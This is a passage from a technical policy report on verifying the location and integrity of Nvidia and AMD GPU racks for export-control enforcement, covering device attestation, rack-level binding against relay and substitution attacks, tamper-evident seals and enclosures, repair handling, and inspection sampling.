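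On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). The service remains optional for other operators.

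The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), about as many as two and a half of the 100-megawatt sites described earlier would hold. So regular, large-scale GPU attestation already exists, although the figure doesn't show how many of those GPUs are Hopper models that the service monitors without attesting.

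### What a passing report leaves out

A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia device was running known firmware when it answered. It also helps with counting GPUs, because each has its own identity and comparing two operators' records would show whether both had claimed the same one. The evidence depends on the GPU's signing key staying secret. An attacker who extracted the key by taking the chip apart could sign false reports.

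The report contains very little about neighbouring devices. A partial exception is an optional entry in the GPU token that lists the GPU's connections to NVLink switches. If 72 GPUs all listed the same switches, a checker could infer that they shared a network, but someone would still have to collect and combine the 72 tokens.

The signed measurements don't show what the GPU is computing. Fleet Intelligence collects utilisation and power figures through software on the operator's computer, but an operator with full control of that computer could presumably alter them. Even accurate figures would leave a lot of doubt about the workload, since a GPU can be equally busy training a new model or answering users' questions.

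The certificate identifies the device and its manufacturer but not its owner, and it stays the same if the device is sold or rented. A regulator would need sales records to connect a GPU to a company.

Nvidia's attestation service records the internet address a request comes from, but this doesn't prove where a machine is, because an operator can route traffic through another country. Fleet Intelligence groups machines by "compute zone", which, according to Nvidia's usage guide, is an optional label that the operator types in when enrolling a machine.

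Nvidia will also use communication delays for its new requirement, according to EconoTimes. A signal takes time to travel, so a quick reply limits how far away the GPU can be. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That could often identify the country a GPU was in, although parts of Singapore and Malaysia are much closer together than 20 miles. It couldn't identify the building or the rack.

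### Who holds the keys and the reference values

Each device's private key stays inside the device, but Nvidia controls almost everything else a verifier relies on. It runs the certificate authority for the keys and decides which measurements count as correct.

A page on the wiki of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, shows this arrangement for one ConnectX-7 card. Anyone can download the card's reference manifest, which lists five expected measurements. Nvidia signed the manifest with its own key, and another Nvidia authority issued the key's certificate, which is valid for 15 years, until the end of 2039.

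A regulator could check a GPU locally with Nvidia's attestation software instead of using Nvidia's cloud service. The software also accepts a custom policy, as Nvidia's *Introduction* to the command-line tool shows. A regulator could use such a policy to reject old firmware that Nvidia still considers valid. If it ran its own verifier, the regulator wouldn't need to trust Nvidia's verdict on each device, but it would still be comparing the device with Nvidia's reference values.

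A match proves that the firmware is a version Nvidia released. It does not show whether that version has a security flaw or a hidden function. Someone would have to examine the firmware itself to find out. Relying on Nvidia's release may be acceptable to the US government, which can inspect and regulate the company directly. It would be harder to accept for a country that suspected Nvidia or the US government of wanting access to its data centres. Several governments could review a firmware release and sign their own list of approved measurements. The existing format could probably support that, since a manifest is just a signed list of values, but Nvidia would have to let the reviewers see its code.

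### AMD's device attestation

AMD uses the same general method in at least one product, the MA35D video processing card. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes how the card returns measurements over SPDM. AMD publishes the expected values in a signed manifest, in the same format that Nvidia uses for its switch trays.

The MA35D is much simpler than the GPUs in Instinct, AMD's line of AI accelerators, and its documentation doesn't establish what the MI455X in a Helios rack can sign. A count of signers like the one for the GB200 is therefore impossible for now. Two Helios racks with 72 MI455X GPUs each could also have different numbers of signers, because manufacturers can change the switch trays.

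## What would it take for a whole rack to attest as one machine?

To treat a rack as a single machine, a checker needs valid signatures from its devices and evidence that the chips belong together and are connected to each other, which engineers call binding. Without that evidence, the checker could find valid signatures on all 198 documented reports from a GB200 rack and still not know whether the 198 devices were in the same building.

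Suppose a company buys a rack and then sends half of its compute trays to a foreign buyer who can't legally own them. A regulator challenges all 72 GPUs. In what is called a relay attack, software at the original site passes 36 of the challenges to the remaining GPUs and forwards the other 36 over the internet. The GPUs abroad sign with their genuine keys, and the regulator receives 72 valid reports. The random number in each challenge proves that the reports are new, but not where the GPUs are. Measuring the response delay might expose a buyer in another country, but probably not one across town.

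A substitution attack is simpler. The owner replaces one genuine device with another, perhaps from a different rack. The new device also passes attestation, because its certificate identifies the device and not the rack it came in.

Nvidia's engineers regard binding as unfinished work. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at the company, gave a conference talk in June about extending it to racks such as Vera Rubin NVL72. Their abstract lists "binding discrete components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks" among the challenges Nvidia has encountered. It also mentions a multi-node solution for Vera Rubin, so Nvidia had at least part of a design by then.

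### Confidential computing on one GPU and on eight

Most practical work on binding comes from confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation and encryption to hide a customer's data from the machine's operator. If the data passes through several chips, the customer has to check all of them, so Nvidia has moved towards attesting chips in groups.

With one GPU, the only connection to protect is the one between the CPU and the GPU. Alibaba Cloud explains that the GPU's driver runs inside a protected environment on the CPU and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU over SPDM, the protocol that also carries attestation requests. After that, only encrypted data crosses the connection. A firewall in the GPU stops other GPUs from reading its memory over NVLink.

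Groups of GPUs were harder because their data crosses NVLink. The original multi-GPU design for Hopper treated the NVLink switches as untrusted, so the sending GPU had to encrypt everything and the receiving GPU had to decrypt it. Nvidia acknowledges that this added delay. Its alternative, Protected PCIe, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted and treats the switches as trusted devices. Nvidia applies this mode to eight GPUs and four switches inside one confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the host can't read.

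Because the switches now handle readable data, the customer needs to attest them too. Nvidia's verifier counts the GPUs and switches, checks their settings, and attests each device. It then runs a topology check to confirm that the devices are connected as expected. The sample output in Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* lists the topology check as a separate stage, after the GPU and switch attestations have passed.

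This is probably the closest working example of binding, but it covers only eight GPUs attached to one computer, where a single operating system can detect them all. A GB200 rack has 18 computers. The customer also runs the verifier for its own protection and has no reason to falsify the result.

Blackwell restored encryption to NVLink. An early software release for the B200 GPU supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, but according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, its HGX B200 and B300 servers can now protect up to eight GPUs together with encrypted NVLink.

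In Nvidia's test of a large language model on a B300 server, confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. The test doesn't isolate the slowdown from encrypting NVLink, but it gives a rough idea of how much throughput operators might lose if a regulator required confidential computing on every machine.

### Vera Rubin and Confidential Bare Metal

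In January 2026, Nvidia announced a much larger protected group, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. StorageReview described it as the first rack-scale platform to offer Nvidia's confidential computing across the entire system. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus (internal data connection) across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and NVLink network. Nvidia now calls the rack a "unified security domain" on its product page.

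Customers can already rent the hardware. Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported on 1 October that the cloud company CoreWeave was offering Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia describes the rack as having rack-wide confidential computing.

It is less clear whether a customer can switch on that protection for a whole Vera Rubin rack today. On 21 October, Nvidia extended confidential computing to more systems. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, names Grace Blackwell NVL72 and two eight-GPU Rubin servers, but not Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia may already have supported Vera Rubin NVL72, or may have left it for later. Nvidia's product page doesn't make clear which, or explain how 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs would prove that they belong to one rack.

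The scope of the Grace Blackwell support is also unclear. Sina reports that Google Cloud is extending confidential computing to its GB300 NVL72 machines, but does not specify whether the protected group is the whole rack or the four GPUs in one tray. Four GPUs might be enough for a customer with a small model, but 18 separately protected trays would leave the binding problem unsolved for a regulator.

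The October announcement also introduced Confidential Bare Metal. On a bare-metal server, the customer rents the whole machine and runs its own software without the cloud company's virtual-machine software underneath. Confidential Bare Metal adds hardware isolation, attestation and access controls to these servers, so an AI developer can run a valuable model on another company's hardware while managing the software itself.

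"Confidential" here means confidential from the cloud company. Nvidia's documentation, which appears to describe the same arrangement, puts the infrastructure's owner outside the trust boundary and the customer's administrators and host software inside it. This suits the customer but would be less useful to a regulator investigating the customer, because those administrators control the software that would gather the evidence.

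### Who the evidence is for

A customer using confidential computing holds the key that unlocks its model and sends the key only after the machine passes attestation. Nvidia describes this as typically a one-time event at start-up. A customer that rents eight GPUs in a 72-GPU rack needs proof that those eight are genuine, but doesn't need an inventory of the other 64.

A regulator would want to know about all 72 GPUs in the rack, who controls them, and whether they are still there a month later. The company that gathers the evidence may have a reason to leave some GPUs out, so the regulator needs repeated checks and a reliable record of how many devices to expect. The regulator also can't enforce the result by withholding a model's decryption key. Encryption that hides data from the operator would also hide the workload from the regulator.

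Nvidia requires overseas neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence because it wants them to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. The requirement serves regulators rather than customers. For now, serving one conflicts with serving the other because the service can't attest GPUs in confidential-computing mode.

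### The nearest public standard

Companies already combine attestation reports from a CPU and its GPUs. Intel's attestation service can cover up to eight GPUs in one request. Intel warns that attesting the GPUs alone is not a complete confidential-computing solution.

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have proposed a common format for such results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a signed token for one confidential virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The token has separate results for the CPU's isolation hardware, the virtual machine's start-up and each GPU, along with an overall verdict. The proposal is an individual IETF draft, so it has no formal standing as a standard, and the May version was set to expire on 22 November 2026.

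The draft includes an optional field for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", with the possible values true, false and unknown. A regulator would want this field for a rack. But Kostal and colleagues define only how to record the answer, not what evidence would justify "true", so two verifiers could presumably fill in the field on different grounds.

Extending the draft to a rack would require adding NVLink switches, for which it has no results, as well as more GPUs. The draft covers one virtual machine on an Intel CPU, whereas a GB200 rack has 18 computers with Nvidia's Grace CPUs. Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. This removes one way for secrets to leak, but fast sharing between GPUs is the main reason to buy a rack-scale system.

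The draft also requires a fixed set of components. Adding a GPU to the running machine breaks the trust model, so the system must block such changes. The attestation result describes the machine only as it was when the evidence was collected. In the draft's sample token, the result stays valid for eight hours, so someone relying on it could miss a change made during that time.

The same sample shows why a regulator should check the detailed results as well as the overall verdict. The token has a positive status for the whole system, yet the detailed results list the CPU platform as out of date and cite two Intel security advisories. A customer might reasonably accept that risk for its own data, but a regulator might have a stricter rule and would need the token to preserve the details.

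A GPU's attestation report includes a field that records the report's purpose and distinguishes infrastructure checks from checks for confidential computing. This field would be useful to a regulator, because a recipient can reject a report obtained for another purpose.

### A rack-level scheme

The following scheme illustrates what binding would require in a GB200. It combines existing techniques with some that vendors have only announced and some that nobody appears to offer.

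1. At the factory, the company assembling the rack records the public key, type and slot of every device that can sign. It signs the resulting list, or manifest. For 198 devices, 48-byte fingerprints of the keys would take up less than 10 kilobytes.
2. A verifier chooses one random number and combines it with a fingerprint of the manifest: challenge = hash(random number, manifest fingerprint). It sends this challenge to every device on the list, and each device signs it together with its firmware measurements.
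3. Each GPU agrees a secret key with every switch chip it connects to, using the NVLink connection itself. Both devices sign the exchange with their attestation keys, and their reports identify the device at the other end of each link.
4. The verifier compares the reports with the manifest and checks that the two ends of each link identify each other. It then signs a combined report with the rack's number, the manifest version, and the GPUs and links that it could confirm.
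5. When a technician replaces a tray, an authorised company signs an amendment listing the devices removed and added. The amendment includes a fingerprint of the previous manifest, so nobody can later delete a repair from the middle of the history.

The manifest would reveal missing devices. If the owner in the earlier example omitted the reports from 36 GPUs, the verifier would know which 36 to ask for. The common challenge would prevent the owner from mixing fresh reports with old ones. Neither would stop a relay attack, though, because the 36 GPUs abroad could still sign the new challenge.

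The keys agreed over NVLink address that attack. A GB200 rack has 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips, with one link between each GPU and each chip, for a total of 1,296 links. The 36 absent GPUs could not complete their key exchanges because the 648 links they would need no longer reach them.

An owner could put a relay device in each empty slot to forward the key exchange to the distant GPU. The ports could detect this by timing the round trip. A signal travels roughly 200 metres through a cable in a microsecond, so a detour to a site 100 kilometres away would add about a millisecond. A detour to the next room would add only a fraction of a microsecond, so the ports would need very precise timing to detect it. If the switches also accepted only traffic encrypted with the new keys, the relay would have to carry the GPU's normal NVLink traffic, up to 1.8 terabytes a second, for the owner to benefit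 from the connection.

The link reports would also reveal extra GPUs. Each switch chip has 72 ports, so if the reports show that all 72 connect to GPUs in the manifest, no port is left for another one. This would establish the size of the NVLink domain, but not how many other racks it exchanges data with over InfiniBand.

It matters which devices hold the encryption keys. In the early Hopper design, the sending and receiving GPUs handled the encryption, and the switches between them were untrusted. Such keys could show which GPUs communicate, but would not identify the switches or the cabinet. That might be enough for a limit on the size of a domain. The switches would also have to take part in the key exchange if the aim were to check a particular rack. Nvidia's account of its eight-GPU Blackwell servers confirms that they encrypt NVLink but doesn't explain how the GPUs agree on their keys.

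| Step | Exists | Announced | Illustrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory manifest | Certified keys in individual devices | | A signed list for the whole rack |
| Common challenge | Fresh challenges to individual devices | | One challenge tied to the manifest |
| Keys agreed over NVLink | Encrypted NVLink in eight-GPU servers | Encrypted NVLink across Vera Rubin NVL72 | Signed proof of both ends of every link |
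| Combined report | Results for a CPU environment and up to eight GPUs | Attestation of Vera Rubin as one system | A result that counts a rack's GPUs and links |
| Signed amendments | | | The whole step |

The manifest looks like the easiest missing piece to add. Nvidia already installs an attestation key in each switch tray before delivery, and certification authorities at its manufacturing facilities sign the certificates. Extending this to the rack would mostly require a reliable list of devices that already have keys. This would be harder where HPE or another manufacturer assembles the final machine and would have to sign the list.

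Proving the links would probably require changes to GPU and switch firmware, and precise timing might require new hardware. The optional list of NVLink connections in Nvidia's GPU token is a start, but a verifier would still need matching evidence from the switches and a reason to believe the connections were direct.

### A tray fails and someone replaces it

Suppose compute tray 7 fails in a GB200 rack running this scheme. The tray's four GPUs and four ConnectX-7 network cards account for eight of the 198 documented reports. Each GPU also has an NVLink connection to each of the 18 switch chips, for a total of 72 connections from the tray.

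| What the verifier finds | Before the failure | Tray 7 missing | New tray, no amendment | New tray, signed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs that attest | 72 | 68 | 72 | 72 |
| Valid device reports | 198 | 190 | 198 | 198 |
| Confirmed NVLink connections | 1,296 | 1,224 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Reports from devices in the current manifest | 198 | 190 | 190 | 198 |

During the failure, the verifier can tell that the eight devices aren't responding, but not why. The tray could be broken, switched off, removed for repair or on its way to another country. An all-or-nothing result would fail the entire rack, even if the other 68 GPUs were working normally. For governance, it would be more useful to report "68 of 72 confirmed" and give the operator a deadline to explain the other four.

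Once a technician installs the new tray, the rack looks complete again. The new GPUs are genuine, their firmware is correct and they have working links to all 18 switch chips. Only the manifest reveals the change, because it still lists the old tray's keys. A verifier that checked only totals would find the same 72 GPUs and 1,296 links as before.

The replacement would require a new attestation of the whole rack. A combined report from that morning would still list the old devices and could mislead anyone relying on it until it expired. The rack could keep running if the verifier left the 68 unaffected GPUs on the approved list while it checked the four new ones. Nvidia advertises "zero downtime" maintenance for Vera Rubin NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), so requiring a shutdown after every repair would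 take away part of what the customer had paid for.

Cryptography alone can't distinguish an honest repair from a substitution, because in both cases genuine new devices have replaced genuine old ones. The difference depends on what happened to the old tray and whether someone other than the owner had a reason to approve the exchange.

A genuine repair should leave several consistent records. The operator reports a fault, the manufacturer ships a replacement from its stock, and the technician returns the old tray. Before signing the amendment, the authorised company checks that the new devices don't appear in another rack's manifest. If they do, the operator may have moved a tray between racks. That can be a sensible repair, but both manifests then need amendments.

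The old tray is harder to account for. If the fault is in its power supply or cooling, the manufacturer can repair it, send its GPUs a fresh challenge and confirm that they are the ones in the manifest. But a badly damaged GPU may not be able to sign anything, in which case someone would have to identify it physically or destroy it. Otherwise, an owner could report four working GPUs as dead, sell them illegally, install a legitimate replacement tray and keep a rack that passed every check.

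Revoking the old GPUs' certificates would make later attestations fail, but the GPUs could still compute, so a buyer who never intended to attest them could still use them. An operating licence could prevent that use if the GPUs needed a valid one to run, although the licence would then have to move to the replacement tray.

These losses could add up. The 100-megawatt site described earlier has about 10,000 compute trays in its 556 racks. If we assume that the operator replaces 2% of the trays each year, about 800 GPUs would leave the site in some 200 repairs, as many GPUs as 11 full racks hold. The amendments would account for every replacement, but a regulator would still need evidence that the old GPUs had reached the manufacturer or been scrapped.

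It also matters who may sign an amendment. A large cloud company may want its own technicians to replace trays without waiting for the manufacturer. But if the company could also approve the change, the regulated party would control another record. As a compromise, the company could file a provisional amendment and start using the new tray, and the manufacturer would confirm the new devices and the return of the old ones within a few weeks. Nvidia already visits customers' sites after delivery to verify that its products are where they should be, and its inspectors could compare the trays they find with the amended manifest.

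## Can a rack be sealed so that tampering shows?

The scheme for attesting a whole rack fails if the owner can extract the devices' signing keys, or alter the hardware around a chip and get a false report signed with a genuine key. Preventing that requires physical protection, which could range from a numbered seal on the door to a cabinet that disables its chips when someone drills into it.

### Why signatures need physical protection

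SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to servers have defeated confidential-computing attestation, including Nvidia's GPU attestation, on machines with Intel and AMD processors. The result may not carry over to a GB200 rack, which uses Nvidia's Grace CPUs, but it shows that a signature's reliability can depend heavily on who has physical access to the machine.

The vendors are open about this limit. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Nvidia's protection covers "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, that it doesn't promise protection against such attacks. AMD takes the same position in its October 2025 security notice and says it plans no fix. The companies sometimes do more than they promise, though. AMD issued mitigations for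 a different physical attack that it also considers out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

The standard advice is to keep servers in secure premises and use cloud providers with independent physical security (The Hacker News, 2025). That makes sense for a customer who trusts the building's owner, but a regulator may suspect the owner, who has the keys and as much time with the hardware as they like. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that most work on chip security protects users from attackers, whereas here the users could be the attackers.

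A seal on the whole rack would also help with binding. The relay attack described earlier depends on removing compute trays, which would break the seal. If someone trustworthy recorded the serial numbers and sealed the cabinet at the factory, an intact seal would be good evidence that all 72 GPUs were still inside, even without precise timing on 1,296 links.

### Seals, meshes and enclosures that generate a key

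The simplest option is a seal that nobody can open without leaving permanent damage, backed by cameras. Petrie and Aarne point out that both are established tools for monitoring nuclear material and that data centres usually have round-the-clock cameras already. A seal probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Skilled attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being caught. The cameras would be less useful if the operator controlled the recordings.

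A conductive mesh is a thin conductor that runs back and forth through the walls of an enclosure. A circuit monitors the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it. IBM's 4767, a cryptographic card that plugs into a server, combines a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors and erases its keys when it detects tampering.

The 4767 has a level 4 rating, the highest under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Devices rated level 3 or above are meant to detect physical attacks and erase their secrets in response. A level 3 device can be fairly simple. One Amazon module has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a tamper switch inside. Level 4 devices are rare. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could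 probably defeat the best enclosures available.

Building an IBM-style mesh around a whole cabinet would be difficult. IBM's manufacturing process requires many intricate steps and intensive quality control, and nobody can open a finished mesh and seal it again. Owners can throw away a cryptographic card that fails, but few would accept throwing away a rack with 72 accelerators.

An enclosure can also generate the secret key. Random manufacturing differences give each mesh slightly different electrical properties, which a circuit can measure at start-up and convert into a key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. If someone cuts the mesh, the measurements change and the circuit can't reproduce the key, so the device can no longer sign its attestation reports. This works without a battery, which would be useful for a rack that spends weeks in transit.

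Generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a design in which the circuit generates the key at start-up and then switches to continuous monitoring. An authorised repair that replaced the mesh would also change the key, so the rack would need a new certificate.

### Radio sensing

Radio sensing can cover a whole computer case without a mesh wrapped around it. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) placed two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits over a range of frequencies, and the other measures the signal's strength at each frequency after it has bounced around the interior. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting an object changes the reflections.

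The system compares each measurement with a reference from when the case was known to be intact. If *a* is the current strength at one frequency and *b* is the reference strength, the difference is:

difference = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

This equals 0 when the two strengths match and approaches 1 as they move apart. A signal at half its reference strength, for example, gives 0.2. The system averages the differences across all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

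Staat and colleagues tested the idea for ten days on a running server whose processors alternated between idle and full load. A robot lowered a one-millimetre-thick metal needle four centimetres into the case through pre-drilled holes. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with laboratory equipment, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips costing less than $5 each.

The test produced no false alarms because the researchers set the threshold above every normal measurement they had recorded. The 117 positions, out of 170 that the needle could reach, were all in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. The researchers suggest adding antennas to cover the rest.

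Fans were a serious problem in a follow-up experiment that Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues ran on a desktop computer (*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, 2025). The researchers used a thinner needle, a shallower insertion and a much narrower band of frequencies than in the earlier experiment. When they set the threshold with the fan off, turning the fan on caused false alarms in 83% of measurements. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of the needle insertions.

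Their remedy was a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, which software can adjust to change how the radio waves bounce. After they tuned the panel to cancel the fan's effect, false alarms fell to 2.4% and the system missed 20% of insertions. With a threshold that allowed no false alarms, it missed 23%.

The results are encouraging for a single computer, but a rack would be much harder. The server in the ten-day test was nine centimetres tall, about the height of two GB200 trays, and a GB200 rack has 27 trays. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, each check of the 556 racks at the 100-megawatt site described earlier would produce about 13 false alarms, and the system would repeat the check every few seconds. Vibration and changes in temperature and humidity during transport could also alter the reference measurement. The monitor needs a battery, because any loss of power has to count as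 a possible breach.

| Method | How tampering shows | Does it work without power? | After an authorised repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal and camera | Damage to the seal, or a recording | The seal does, the camera doesn't | Fit and record a new seal |
| Conductive mesh | The electrical reading changes | No | Replace the mesh |
| Key-generating enclosure | The device can't reproduce its key | Yes, but the result appears at the next start-up | Replace the enclosure and certify a new key |
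| Radio sensing | The pattern of reflections changes | No | Take a new reference measurement |

### How large to make the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne argue that a larger enclosure is quicker to develop but more likely to need opening. A rack-sized enclosure could follow MGX, the open rack standard that the NVL72 uses. It could save considerable time compared with building governance hardware into the accelerators, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins work to reach most frontier AI development.

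A larger enclosure has more surface in which to find a flaw. If an attacker needed a week to get through any enclosure undetected, attacking racks would yield 72 accelerators a week, compared with four for sealed trays and one for sealed chips. A tight enclosure around the chip leaves less room for tools, and breaking it would probably require specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two types of enclosure, so that the larger one makes it harder to bring such tools near the chip.

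Using fewer enclosures would reduce false alarms, which O'Gara and colleagues expect to cause trouble in clusters of thousands of chips. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years, a site with 556 sealed racks would have about 56 a year, or roughly one a week. The same site with 40,000 separately sealed chips would have 4,000 a year, or 11 a day. Each rack alarm would affect 72 accelerators instead of one, so the total number affected would be similar, but a training run that used the whole site would face far fewer interruptions.

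The boundary also determines which data needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, compared with 0.5% for the traffic that leaves over its slower connection. If the seal surrounded the whole rack, a designer could leave NVLink unencrypted and encrypt only the data leaving the cabinet. Security would then depend more on the seal, because anyone who got through it could read the NVLink traffic, and the rack would lose the link keys that could otherwise prove which devices were connected.

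### Openings for power, coolant and cables

A working rack can't be a closed box. HPE's liquid-cooled GB200 rack still releases 17 kilowatts of heat into the air, about as much as 14 GPUs produce at full power. Roughly a cubic metre of air has to pass through the cabinet every second to carry that heat away, assuming the air warms by 15 degrees.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vents with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside. A radio sensor could monitor the foam's shape. Coolant pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Alternatively, the coolant inside the enclosure could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat through a metal wall to the building's coolant, so no liquid would cross the boundary. But this heat exchanger would be another part that could leak or clog, and if it were inside the seal, repairing it would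 mean opening the rack.

The power shelves handle no data, so they could sit outside the seal, where technicians could replace them freely. But the owner would then control the electricity entering the enclosure, so the sealed part would need its own sensors to detect abnormal voltages and a battery to keep those sensors running during a power cut.

The network cables and management ports also have to stay connected, so a seal can show that nobody has altered the hardware, but it can't show what the rack is computing or which other racks it is working with.

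### The repair problem

Any authorised repair inside the enclosure breaks the seal, and a rack has many parts that can fail. If each GPU independently has a 1% chance of needing service in a year, the probability that a 72-GPU rack needs opening that year is 1 − 0.99⁷², or about 52%. With a 5% chance per GPU, it rises to 97.5%.

These rates are illustrative. The table also includes 0.5%, which matches the earlier assumption that an operator replaces 2% of its compute trays each year. The three-year columns use the accelerator lifetime that O'Gara and colleagues assume.

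| Yearly chance that a GPU needs service | Rack opened within one year | Rack opened within three years | Tray opened within one year | Tray opened within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 66% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 52% | 89% | 4% | 11% |
| 5% | 97.5% | over 99.9% | 19% | 46% |

The calculation covers only GPUs. Failures of CPUs, switches, network cards, pumps and connectors would raise the figures. But failures often come in groups, as when one leak damages all four GPUs in a tray, so fewer racks would need opening for a given number of failed GPUs. Operators' repair records would give much better estimates, ideally with separate figures for faults that require opening the rack and those that a restart can fix.

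If a regulator wanted 90% of racks to stay closed for three years, only about 0.05% of GPUs, or one in 2,000, could need service each year, even if nothing else in the rack ever failed. A rule against ever opening a sealed rack therefore looks unrealistic unless the rack can keep working with some broken parts.

Petrie and Aarne propose building in spare capacity for this reason. Suppose an operator buys a 72-GPU rack but needs only 64 working GPUs. If 1% of GPUs fail each year, more than 99.9% of racks would still have 64 working GPUs after three years, compared with about 28% of racks at a 5% failure rate. The eight spares make up 11% of the GPUs. As a rough guide, they consider an added cost of 5% acceptable if regulation requires it, and 20% if there is high-level support. The added cost would be lower than 11% if the operator used the spares until other GPUs failed, or already kept spares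 for its own purposes.

Spare GPUs don't help if a shared part fails. A sealed GB200 NVL72 would have to be opened after losing a single switch tray. Helios can keep running after such a loss, which would make it a better candidate for long-term sealing.

Another approach is to seal each tray and leave the rack open. When a tray failed, a technician would remove it with its seal intact and send it to an authorised workshop, while the other trays kept running. If 1% of GPUs failed each year, about 4% of compute trays would need to be removed. The site would have about 15,000 sealed compute and switch trays instead of 556 sealed racks. The cabling at the back would stay exposed, so a regulator would still need signed links and signed tray replacements to know which trays formed a machine.

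The third option is to let technicians open the rack while an inspector watches, records the change and fits a new seal. An inspector would have to be on site almost all the time. If 1% of its GPUs failed each year, the 100-megawatt site would have about 400 failures, slightly more than one a day. At 5%, it would have 2,000, or five or six a day.

Spare capacity would make supervision easier because repairs could wait. If inspectors opened each rack with a failed GPU once a year, they would open about 286 racks at the 1% rate and 542 at the 5% rate. Operators might object to leaving expensive GPUs broken for months, but they could pay for an earlier visit.

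### How many racks would an inspector need to check?

An inspector doesn't have to examine every seal. If a fraction *p* of racks has been altered and the inspector checks *n* racks at random, the probability of finding at least one altered rack is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of racks in a large fleet have been altered, 149 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number hardly depends on fleet size, so 149 inspections would be enough for either 10,000 or 100,000 racks.

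The number of inspections needed depends heavily on how small a share of altered racks the regulator wants to detect. If only 0.2% of racks have been altered, it takes about 1,500 inspections to have a 95% chance of finding one. If 2% of the racks at the 556-rack site had been altered, that would be 11 racks with 792 GPUs, and 132 inspections would be enough because each check noticeably reduces the number of racks left. If the owner had altered only one rack, the inspector would have to check 529 of the 556 for the same chance of finding it.

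The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every altered rack. If inspections miss 20% of altered racks, as the improved radio system missed 20% of needle insertions, the inspector needs 186 inspections instead of 149. The inspector also has to choose the racks, give the owner no time to repair or replace seals, and work from a complete list, because a rack that the owner never declared can't be in the sample.

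Rack seals require fewer inspections than tray seals when tampering is spread thinly. Suppose the owner alters one tray in each of 11 racks. If the racks are sealed, all 11 seals show the tampering, and inspecting 132 racks is enough. If only the trays are sealed, the 11 altered trays are among about 10,000 compute trays, and the inspector would need to check about 2,400. Checking a tray's seal might be quicker than checking a rack's, but probably not 18 times quicker if a technician has to pull out each tray.

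Repeated inspections help because a broken seal stays broken. If inspectors check a random quarter of a site's racks each year, an owner who alters one rack has a 25% chance of being caught in the first year and a 58% chance of being caught within three years. That may be enough to deter a company with a lot to lose.

### Owners who would break the seal openly

All of this assumes that the owner fears detection. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories of setting. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still don't want to be caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend a lot and don't care whether they are caught.

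Seals and inspections suit owners who have good reasons not to be caught tampering. A cloud company, for example, depends on new chips, export licences and customers' trust, all of which it could lose over a broken seal. But a government that had decided to abandon an agreement could cut every seal in a data centre in one afternoon. So could a company that expected to finish a forbidden training run before anyone could punish it. Inspectors would find out, but the owner could keep using the accelerators.

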